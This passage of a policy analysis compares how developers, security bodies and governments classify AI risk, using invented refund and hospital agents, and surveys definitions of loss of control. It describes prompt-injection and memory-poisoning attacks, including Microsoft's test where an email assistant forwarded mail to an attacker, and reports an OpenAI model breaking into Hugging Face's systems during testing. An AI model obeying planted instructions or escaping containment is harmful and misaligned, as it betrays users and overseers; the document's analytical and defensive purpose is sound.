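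Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the government later said it intended to give AISI a statutory basis. But in December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one all-encompassing bill. A narrow law could still, for example, require developers to submit their most capable models to AISI for testing before release.

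Open-weight models would be hard to control through either cooperation or a testing duty, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, and a British regulator could not recall the copies. AISI estimated in 2026 that two leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, an equally capable open model would appear between March and June 2027, although AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. The remaining defence would be better-protected networks, and after the December test the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risks.

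## Companies: capability thresholds and lists of agent security failures

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity on a scale it wrote itself. Other leading developers have similar scales, which grade a model by the most dangerous things it can do. Security specialists instead list the ways an agent already in use can fail. For the online shop's refund agent, the developer of the underlying model would ask whether the model could help someone build a weapon, while a security specialist would ask whether a customer could trick the agent into paying out.

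METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in most of them. Eight of the policies set conditions for halting development. Only seven include capability elicitation, which means giving a model as much help as possible during a test. Without it, a company may underestimate what its model can do.

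### OpenAI: two levels in three categories

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up the development of better AI. According to AINews, OpenAI decides whether a capability needs safeguards by considering whether the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new and immediate.

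Each category in OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in the 2025 revision, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and added research categories for dangers such as self-replication.

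The safeguards depend on the category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a High rating in biology and chemistry requires security controls and, for models released outside the company, protection against misuse. Only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. The commentary notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating.

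OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to plan and carry out new attacks on hardened targets, an ability the UK's December test examined. The second is to find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, Astra became the first model to receive that rating.

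Around the same time, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded to both events by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold.

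OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

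OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, but does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Its November ratings still use the three categories. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, had the same ratings except for self-improvement, where it was below High. China's draft grading standard would keep only the highest grade in each profile, which would hide this difference between the two models.

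### Anthropic: from a promise to a report

Anthropic used to make a stricter commitment. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level's safeguards.

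In February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reasons included that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

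Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons, the lower one concerns help with known weapons and the higher one concerns new weapons. Other parts of the policy cover sabotage by a model and the automation of research. The main additions are a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out Anthropic's plans for improving its safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and are subject to rules on redactions and outside review. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July, keeps this structure and, like version 3.0, has notes on the AI Safety Levels in an appendix.

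*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by one of the people who devised such policies, explains that they were originally meant to give a company's staff an urgent reason to build protections, by having the company declare in advance that a model would be unsafe without them. A roadmap creates less pressure, because missing a goal does not stop the next model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, nevertheless concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep. It welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

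### Google DeepMind: critical and tracked levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, defines five "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. For each one, it recommends a security level, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND, for protecting the model's weights from theft.

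| Critical capability level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Help people with low or medium resources cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyber | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
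| Research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind sets its security levels by weighing the danger of a model being stolen against the cost of protecting it. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model with strong cyber abilities, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage, so it does not consider higher security worth the cost. It recommends much stronger protection for a model that can automate research, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build far more dangerous models quickly.

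The company tests models against these levels before their first release. It also sets earlier alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve that case before release. For the two research levels, the body must also approve risky uses inside Google, such as building security infrastructure.

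A model reaches the research acceleration level only after progress has sped up, and by then the company may already have used the model to build its successor. The alert threshold could give earlier warning, but only if someone can predict the model's effect on progress from tests or early signs in the company's own research.

Version 3.1 also introduced two "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other covers stealth and situational awareness in a model that might undermine human control. It replaces a separate exploratory category for misalignment. The framework does not give figures for "significant" or "severe", whereas California's SB 53 uses numbers of deaths and dollar amounts. The revision also raised the recommended security for the first three critical levels to 2+, which adds protection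 against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers these changes an improvement but calls the new section on governance thin.

### Developers as judges of their own models

Developers have a good claim to do this work because they usually see a dangerous ability first. OpenAI's August warning about Astra followed only a few days of internal tests. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion the night before it told the public. Some evidence also exists only inside a company. Google DeepMind, for instance, can use its own research records to judge how much its models speed up that research, and an outside tester could not easily reproduce that assessment.

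But a company that sees a model first may still misjudge it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that assigns safeguards by measured ability can fail this way, because if the measurement is too low, the safeguards will be too weak.

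Developers also decide when to change their own rules. AINews reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind can conclude that releasing a model adds little risk partly because a rival's equally capable model has weak safeguards. It can also move an alert threshold if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

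The reasoning about rivals is sound for a single release. If criminals can already use an unprotected model, withholding an equally capable one may protect nobody. But if the whole industry follows this reasoning, the least careful company sets the standard. Each competitor could then relax its safeguards and correctly say that its own release made little difference.

OpenAI gave its own model, Astra, the highest rating and accepted delays and extra computing costs, which suggests that companies do not always choose convenient ratings. A state law, SB 53, also requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit that law and the EU's Code of Practice. But SB 53's requirement leaves developers free to choose their own thresholds. Shared thresholds would remove that freedom, and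 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point for common safety standards.

### Lists of the ways agents fail

A company that runs an agent can do little with a Critical rating except choose another model or limit what the agent can reach. The lists from security specialists are more useful to it. OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. A large community of practitioners developed it, with expert review, as Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar note in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026). The refund agent could fail in all ten ways:

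| OWASP entry | How it could affect the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A hidden instruction in a complaint redirects the agent |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its payment tool to refund the same order repeatedly |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker exploits the agent's access to the finance manager's account |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The shop installs a plug-in that an attacker has altered |
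| Unexpected code execution | The shop's server runs a customer's message as a program |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false record says a customer always qualifies for a refund |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message appears to come from the warehouse's agent |
| Cascading failures | One agent's mistake about stock spreads to ordering, pricing and refunds |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a payment because the agent's false explanation sounds convincing |
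| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended role and keeps acting harmfully |

OWASP's entries on hijacking, tools, identity and memory closely match the four agent risks in TC260's framework. OWASP also covers failures between software agents, which TC260's four entries leave out. One incident can fall under two OWASP entries, because some describe methods of attack, such as memory poisoning, and others describe how damage spreads, such as cascading failures. This overlap matters little for a checklist, but it would distort any count of incidents by category.

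Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published a broader taxonomy in April 2025. The team started with failures it had found in agents at Microsoft, then refined the list with other teams in the company and outside practitioners. The taxonomy classifies each failure as security or safety, and as novel or existing. Security failures involve an attack on the agent, while safety failures harm users or other people, often without an attacker. Novel failures arise only with agents. Existing failures also affect other AI systems but become more likely or more serious when the system can act.

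In Microsoft's scheme, novel security failures include an attacker impersonating an agent, or changing the order in which several agents work so that they skip a check. One novel safety failure is the loss of organisational knowledge, when a company hands agents so much work that its staff forget how to do it. Existing failures include excessive permissions, memory poisoning, hallucination and misread instructions, so the scheme would cover a refund agent that refunds everyone to reduce complaints.

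The team tested one of these failures on an email assistant with a memory. An attacker sent an email telling the assistant to remember that certain messages should go to the attacker's address. The assistant stored the instruction and later forwarded such messages in about 40% of attempts. When the team told the assistant to check its memory before replying, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. This change made the assistant better at its job but easier to exploit. The underlying model was the same, so a capability rating for that model would not have revealed the difference.

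### A scale on which a higher level means more protection

The Chinese guide to grading AI assistants combines a list of weak points with a scale. Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, released it with other organisations in June 2026. As 曹 and 向 describe them, the levels rise from basic legal compliance to defences against the most persistent attackers:

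- L1, basic: minimum compliance and simple protection;
- L2, advanced: audits and protection against ordinary risks;
- L3, autonomous: protection throughout the assistant's life cycle against more serious attacks;
- L4, collaborative: security across several agents, devices or organisations;
- L5, self-governing: several layers of defence, with records that auditors can trace.

The guide sets requirements for each stage of an agent's work: input, perception, decisions, memory, tools, execution and collaboration. For example, an assistant should keep conversations separate in its memory, and a person should review dangerous operations before the assistant carries them out. Some fields have extra rules. In finance, a person must review any operation that moves money, and in healthcare an assistant's advice cannot replace a licensed doctor's. Assessors check documents and settings, and try to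 break into the system.

L5 is the label for assistants with the strongest protection and Critical is the label for models with the most dangerous abilities, so the same product could have both. For example, a bank might build an assistant on GPT-6.2 Astra and add enough controls to reach L5. One of the guide's experts told Xinhua that buyers should first judge the risk of their setting and then choose an assistant with a matching level. Following that advice requires a danger scale as well as a protection scale.

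Google DeepMind's security levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels also grade protection, but developers apply the higher levels to more dangerous models, so a high level also indicates a more dangerous model. A buyer could easily mistake L5 in the Chinese guide for a similar warning, especially because the names "autonomous" and "self-governing" sound like descriptions of how independently an assistant acts.

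The guide also stresses the need for an authoritative source of knowledge, and the article recommends the news archive of Xinhua, one of the guide's publishers. Xinhua's interest in this advice doesn't undermine the guide's requirements for memory or permissions, which resemble OWASP's concerns, but an assessor should not treat the use of Xinhua's material as proof that an assistant is secure.

### How far other frameworks cover agents

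Eticas, an AI auditing company, has tried to measure how many frameworks deal specifically with agents. Its taxonomy has a separate category for agents, divided into autonomous tool use and failures among several agents. For the July 2026 version, its auditors manually compared their categories with 18 outside frameworks. A framework has a close match if at least one Eticas subcategory corresponds closely or exactly to something in it. The counts below come from Galdon Clavell and colleagues' published table.

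| Eticas category | Close match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The five close matches for agents are OWASP's list; AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents; the Cloud Security Alliance's agent profile for NIST's framework; IBM's AI Risk Atlas; and AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks from regulations and company policies. The EU AI Act and NIST's original framework match less closely. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that an audit of an agent under the AI Act will be incomplete unless the auditor also uses one of the specialised frameworks.

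They attribute the gap to timing, since agents spread in about eighteen months while laws and standards take years. They say every framework with direct coverage dates from 2025 or later. But this leaves out AIR 2024, which their own table lists as a close match. A framework could therefore cover part of the subject before agents became common.

The total of eleven also overstates the gap. Five of those frameworks cover a single subject, such as privacy or transparency, so there is little reason for them to discuss agents. The 18 do not include the EU's Code of Practice, which covers autonomy and tool use, or the three developers' frameworks. Eticas describes its mappings as tentative. It also sells audits, so it benefits from the view that existing rules are insufficient.

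TC260's framework is among the eleven because the auditors used version 2.0. Version 3.0, which lists agent risks separately, would probably count as a close match in an updated comparison.

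## What should be classified: the model, the system or the use

Frameworks that cover the same danger can still classify different things. California's frontier law applies to models, OWASP lists failures, and the EU's high-risk class depends on what a provider intends a system to do. One piece of hospital software can therefore have several labels, and changing the software may change only some of them.

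### Five things that can carry the label

Classifying the model makes sense because a developer can retrain it once and correct every product built on it, whereas a regulator who began with the products might have to find thousands of them. Some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, also exist before anyone builds a product. But the classification can't reflect what customers later connect to the model. A model too weak to help build a weapon could still do great damage if it had permission to delete a hospital's records.

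*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a paper from Singapore, makes the case for labelling the assembled system. It starts from the actions a system can carry out autonomously, such as running code or managing files. It calls these actions capabilities, though AI companies use that word for what a model can do in a test. The paper argues that rules for individual tools would be too detailed and soon out of date, because many search tools enable the same action while one connection to a code-hosting site enables several. People without technical training also find it easier to think about risks from actions. The paper cites research in which agents were more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models inside them, a difference that a label on the model alone would not reflect.

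The method produces a list of specific risks. Each entry combines a source (a component, a design choice or a capability), a way of failing (the agent's own error, outside manipulation or a faulty tool) and the resulting hazard. For example, an agent that can manage data might overwhelm a database with repeated queries and take the whole application offline.

Khoo and colleagues also assume that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, which isn't always true. An agent that can only make payments, but without limit, could do more damage than one that searches the web, writes text and edits files. A system that is harmless in a shop can be dangerous in a hospital, so they advise organisations to consider the setting as well.

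The argument for classifying agents by use is that the rules depend on the field an agent works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Nannini and colleagues point out that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design is little help in working out which rules apply. Classifying by use works badly for a general assistant, because users choose its tasks after the provider has classified it. Even for EU law, Nannini and colleagues say that a provider's basic task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and much of that list describes the system.

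China's *Implementation Opinions* classify individual decisions, which lets an agent act freely on small matters and ask permission for serious ones. But decisions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. If a hospital's agent postpones a patient's appointment by a day once, it does little harm, but if it does so every day, the patient never sees a doctor.

OWASP names types of failure, which points engineers to a fix whatever the model or sector. But the names don't show how severe a failure is. False information in an agent's memory might cause an error in a canteen's menu or delay a cancer patient's treatment.

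China has graded more than one of these units. According to SESEC, version 1.0 of TC260's framework included only the idea of grading AI systems, and version 2.0 added the grading of risks. The July 2026 draft standard grades applications.

### One hospital agent under each scheme

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A company sells a hospital an agent that reads referral letters, ranks patients by urgency and books their appointments. It serves 200,000 patients, and a clinician approves each ranking before the agent books anything. Another company trained the agent's language model, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. To compare the rules, suppose hospitals in the EU, California, China and England all buy the same agent.

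In the EU, the agent is probably high-risk, but it's uncertain which rule would make it so. If its ranking informs diagnosis or treatment, medical device law is likely to require an independent assessment, which would make the agent high-risk as a regulated product. Annex III fits less well. It covers emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare, but an ordinary referral isn't an emergency, and the ranking affects when patients see a doctor more than whether they do. If Annex III did apply, the duties would start eight months earlier than for regulated products, and the provider couldn't use the exemption for minor tasks, because automatically evaluating people's health is profiling.

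The EU also classifies the model inside the agent. The model's position under the EU and California thresholds is:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁵ = 3

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.3

The model's training computation is three times the EU's threshold, so the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The resulting duties fall on its developer, not on the hospital or the agent's supplier. Under California's SB 53, the same model has less than a third of the computation needed to count as a frontier model. Its developer would have to add more than 7 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning before the law applied to it.

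China's draft standard requires more judgement. The scenario is healthcare, and of the task types that China Briefing lists, the ranking counts as decision support as long as the clinician approves it, while the booking is closer to autonomous control. A delayed cancer referral could kill someone, so "major", the fourth of five grades, is plausible for the whole agent. But the grade also depends on likelihood, and another assessor might reasonably choose "relatively serious". Framework 3.0 also considers scale, which is hard to judge here because 200,000 patients is a lot for one hospital but few for a national health app.

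TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (January 2026), a guide to using AI securely, recommends assessing the safety maturity of every organisation that builds or runs an application. Each organisation's level should be at least as high as the application's grade, and any organisation that falls short should improve or be replaced. A hospital with a "major" agent would therefore need a high maturity level itself as well as a capable supplier. The guide also recommends giving staff a way to take control immediately and testing whether important decisions are explainable and withstand interference. TC260 is separately seeking contributors for a healthcare guide.

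NIST has no class for the agent. A Californian hospital could apply NIST's risk management framework to it, as to any other AI system. CAISI's hijacking tests are also relevant, because a referral letter comes from outside the hospital and could contain a hidden instruction to put one patient first. The framework and the tests are both voluntary, though federal medical device law may apply to the agent's ranking of patients.

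England has no AI class either, but several regulators could be involved. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would regulate the software if it is a medical device. The Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital's care, and the data protection regulator oversees the hospital's use of patient records. AISI could test the model, but the result wouldn't give the agent a legal status.

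The developer's capability level depends on tests of the model, so it can't be worked out from these facts. If the model is below OpenAI's High level in every category, a poor ranking of referrals wouldn't change that rating, since none of the categories concerns hospital administration. Other developers' scales have similarly narrow aims. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

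### Changing one fact at a time

In the first variation, the agent gains authority to pay private clinics when the hospital is full. In the second, it keeps its original powers but no longer needs the clinician's approval. In the third, it still needs that approval, but the supplier replaces the model with one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Scheme | Original agent | With payments | Without approval | With the larger model |
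|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU system class | Probably high-risk | No change | No change | No change |
| EU model class | Presumption of systemic risk | No change | No change | No change |
| California SB 53 | Below the threshold | No change | No change | Frontier model |
| China's draft standard | Plausibly "major" | Probably no change | Ranking becomes autonomous control; grade may rise | Grade may change |
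| China's *Implementation Opinions* | Ranking needs authorisation | Payments need their own category | Ranking becomes the agent's decision | No change |
| NIST guidance | No class | No class; new attacks to test | No class; new risks to manage | No class; tests need repeating |
| UK regulators | No AI class | Usually the same regulators | Same regulators; stricter data rules | Same regulators |
| Developer's level | Below High | No change | No change | May rise after tests |

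Giving the agent authority to make payments barely changes its classification, although it gives fraudsters a reason to attack the agent. The EU doesn't list paying a clinic as a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues treat a finance agent as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness, which this one doesn't do. In China, the overall grade follows the strictest result, so a moderate financial risk doesn't change a grade already set by the risk to patients. The Chinese guide to grading AI assistants includes human review of payments as a rule for finance, but a hospital could argue that it isn't a financial business.

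Even a classification by capability may not reflect the change. Khoo and colleagues put processing payments and making reservations under the same heading, "Business Transactions", and the agent already makes reservations, so it arguably had this capability from the start. Their list of specific risks would still grow. TC260's draft guide similarly recommends updating an application's safety requirements when a new risk appears, whether or not the grade changes.

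Removing the clinician's approval has more effect on the labels for decisions. Under the *Implementation Opinions*, the ranking moves from decisions that need the user's authorisation to those the agent makes autonomously, if regulators allow that for patients. Under the draft standard, the ranking is no longer decision support. TC260's guide recommends repeating the safety tests after a marked change in an application's setting, level of intelligence or scale, and returning to the planning stage if the safety design no longer works. Removing the approval should probably count as a change in intelligence, even though the software is no more capable than before, because China Briefing describes the draft standard's measure of intelligence as including autonomy.

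The EU's high-risk class stays the same because the agent's purpose is still to rank patients, although the supplier may no longer meet the human oversight requirement once it applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does distinguish the two versions, because it restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, with tighter conditions for health data. But this rule may have applied to the hospital even when a clinician approved the rankings. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. A clinician who approved hundreds of rankings without reading them would be in a similar position to a bank that simply followed the score.

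The larger model is at twice California's threshold, so SB 53 now applies to its developer. It is at 20 times the EU threshold, up from three times, but the same presumption applies. If the agent predates the EU's high-risk duties, the new model might count as a significant design change, and the agent's supplier would then have to meet those duties.

The patients may be safer with the larger model, since a more capable model could misread fewer referral letters. The clearest change in classification is therefore a poor guide to the risk to the hospital's patients. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, for which model size is more relevant.

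### A harmless model in a dangerous assembly

Now suppose that the supplier chooses a much smaller model, with 8 × 10²⁴ training operations. It is below both compute thresholds and too weak for any company's capability levels, but the agent still ranks 200,000 patients. If it wrongly gave 0.5% of them a low priority in a year, and 2% of those patients suffered serious harm as a result, the toll would be:

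200,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 20 people

The EU's high-risk rules would still apply to this agent because of its purpose. SB 53 would not apply, and even if the agent used a frontier model, 20 injuries spread over a year wouldn't meet the law's threshold of more than 50 in a single incident. Patients could sue under ordinary negligence law, but only after being harmed.

The EU's AI Act also has a gap. If the agent stopped ranking patients and only booked appointments and paid clinics, it would probably no longer be a medical device or match an Annex III use. If it also ran on the small model, neither the agent's supplier nor the model's developer would have the Act's heaviest duties, even though a hijacked agent could empty the hospital's account. Classifying the system by its permissions, rather than its purpose or model, would account for this risk.

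A dangerous model can also be part of a harmless system. If a hospital used a model with a Critical cybersecurity rating to write its canteen menus, strict rules for the menu system would achieve nothing, but someone who stole the model's weights could use them to attack computer networks. The developer's rating of the model is therefore still necessary even when the product is trivial.

When an agent injures someone, it can be hard to establish whether the fault lay in the model, how the supplier assembled the system, or how the hospital used it. For applications that can affect people's physical safety, TC260's draft guide encourages organisations to set up relief in advance and pay it immediately and unconditionally after a major accident. Victims could then get help before anyone establishes fault, but paying them wouldn't show which organisation needs to change something to prevent another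 accident.

### What incident data could settle

The dispute is partly empirical. Regulators could check whether the model, the system or the use best predicts harm if they knew all three for each incident and how many agents had run without trouble. Suppose agents with an approval step caused ten accidents and agents without one also caused ten. If there were 1,000 agents with the step and 100 without it, the accident rates would be 1% and 10%.

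Careful hospitals might both keep the approval step and buy better models, which would make the two effects hard to separate. The most useful evidence would therefore come from cases where only one thing changed, as in the variations above. When a developer replaces the model under thousands of otherwise identical agents, any change in the accident rate is evidence about the model. If a hospital drops only the approval step, a change in its accident rate is evidence about the system. Finding that the same product causes more harm in hospitals than in shops would support classifying by use.

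Engin and Hand (2025) propose tracking a system's decision authority, autonomy and accountability instead of giving it one fixed label. An organisation would add controls whenever one of the three crossed a threshold, so removing the clinician would immediately affect which controls applied. Khoo and colleagues object that the dimensions are hard to quantify and the thresholds hard to set. Data on accident rates at different levels of autonomy would at least give organisations a basis for choosing a threshold.

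The existing evidence comes mainly from security tests and doesn't favour classifying the model, the system or the use over the others. CAISI's hijacking competition suggests that the choice of model matters, while Microsoft's test of an email assistant suggests that how the system is built around the model matters too. Neither test measured how much harm agents cause in ordinary use.

Reporting rules could also bias the answer. California collects reports about frontier models, and the EU's incident duties apply to models with systemic risk and, later, to high-risk systems. If the booking and payment agent ran on a small model and lost a hospital's money, the incident might not appear in either set of reports. A researcher who relied on those reports would find that serious incidents involve large models and listed uses, partly because the law requires reports about those models and uses.

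Incident data will settle less about catastrophes, because they are rare. When no event has occurred in *n* independent trials, statisticians put the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability at roughly:

3 ÷ *n*

If 300 frontier models each ran for a year without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be about 1% per model per year, which would be far too high for an event that might kill many people. For such disasters, regulators will have to rely on pre-deployment tests of what models can do.

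## Whether loss of control is a risk category

Regulators would have to judge some disasters from tests, including an AI system that people can no longer stop or correct. Most frameworks mention this danger in some way, but "loss of control" can mean anything from an agent breaking a rule during a test to the end of human authority over AI. In 2026, agents from leading developers entered real organisations' systems without anyone telling them to, so the categories can now be checked against actual events.

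### How the frameworks word it

The EU's Code of Practice has the strongest requirement on loss of control, which is one of the four risks that developers must always assess. A model that ignored its developer's commands for an hour could meet the Code's description, because people could not reliably direct it. It would not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), compares the two texts because both came out of large consultations. It finds that they differ in the outcomes they cover and in the expected timing.

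TC260 addresses loss of control in one principle and three risk groups of Framework 3.0. In Principle 1.5, it calls for action against agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Under inherent risks, it lists models that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards or refuse instructions. Under application risks, it lists autonomous cyberattacks, in which an agent with a legitimate task forms the intention to attack and then does so. It classes AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk.

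The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, is broad enough to cover all of these. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. In general use, it can mean that something no longer works according to rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. A refund agent that exceeds its spending limit fits the first sense even if the shop can switch it off at once.

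Earlier versions of the framework focused on the distant future. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 text said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 text added that a sudden leap in intelligence could come first. The preface to version 3.0 keeps some of this concern, warning of a "self-accelerating trend" (quoted in Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026), but the new entries on models and agents describe behaviour that developers have already reported.

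China's *Implementation Opinions* use "loss of control" in a more everyday sense, listing "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. The Straits Times reports that the document also calls on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act count a model's evasion of control as a catastrophic risk only when the harm exceeds their thresholds for deaths and damage. California also requires developers to report loss of control as a "critical safety incident", as Stix and colleagues note, but only when it causes death or bodily injury.

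The AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, defines loss of control much more broadly. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises the definition, which includes a system that behaves contrary to instructions, operates beyond its intended scope or subverts a shutdown mechanism. The last item is unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity. If the harm condition applies only to that item, a refund agent overpaying one customer would count as a loss-of-control scenario.

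NIST's list of twelve generative AI risks has no entry called loss of control. It does include relying too much on a system, which is one way people could gradually lose control. The Berkeley profile for agents goes further and covers unsupervised execution and self-proliferation, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*.

The UK government tests for loss of control but has not published a definition of it. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the science department defines the term and whether other departments share that definition. The minister Kanishka Narayan's answer of 5 March, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not define the term or mention other departments. Narayan said many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to AISI's research, including a consortium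 that is distributing up to £27 million for alignment work.

The developers' frameworks mostly divide loss of control into abilities or behaviours that a company can test. The table gives each document's wording and shows whether the risk is only named or also has practical effect.

| Document | Nearest wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Operative; assessment is compulsory for developers following the Code |
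| Framework 3.0 | Agents out of control; autonomous cyberattack; escape from human control | Operative for agents, through recommended human approval; named as a derivative risk |
| *Implementation Opinions* | "Operational loss of control" | Named, with instructions to develop safeguards |
| SB 53 | A model evading its developer's or user's control | Operative |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Operative from January 2027 |
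| NIST's generative AI list | Relying too much on a system | Named in part |
| UK government | No definition in the minister's answer | Named by the minister; operative in AISI's tests |
| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment safeguards within the cybersecurity category | Operative in part |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Stealth and situational awareness that might undermine human control | Operative, as a tracked level |
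| Anthropic's policy | Sabotage by a model | Operative, under that name |

### Three degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues argue that without an agreed definition of loss of control, officials could raise false alarms over small failures and miss real warnings. They looked for a usable one in other industries but found that the meaning varies even within a single industry. In car safety, the term can mean that a vehicle turns away from the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

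They then took twelve scenarios from writing about AI and placed them on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The scales run from 0 to 100 and are arbitrary, with economic impact as a proxy. From this graph, Stix and colleagues derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
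- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The line between the first two comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which US security agencies use to identify events of national importance. An event below its threshold for economic losses is a deviation. An agent that refunded every customer for a weekend would be a deviation, while agents that disrupted payments across the country for weeks would probably be above the threshold. The upper line depends on permanence and extreme severity rather than a sum of money.

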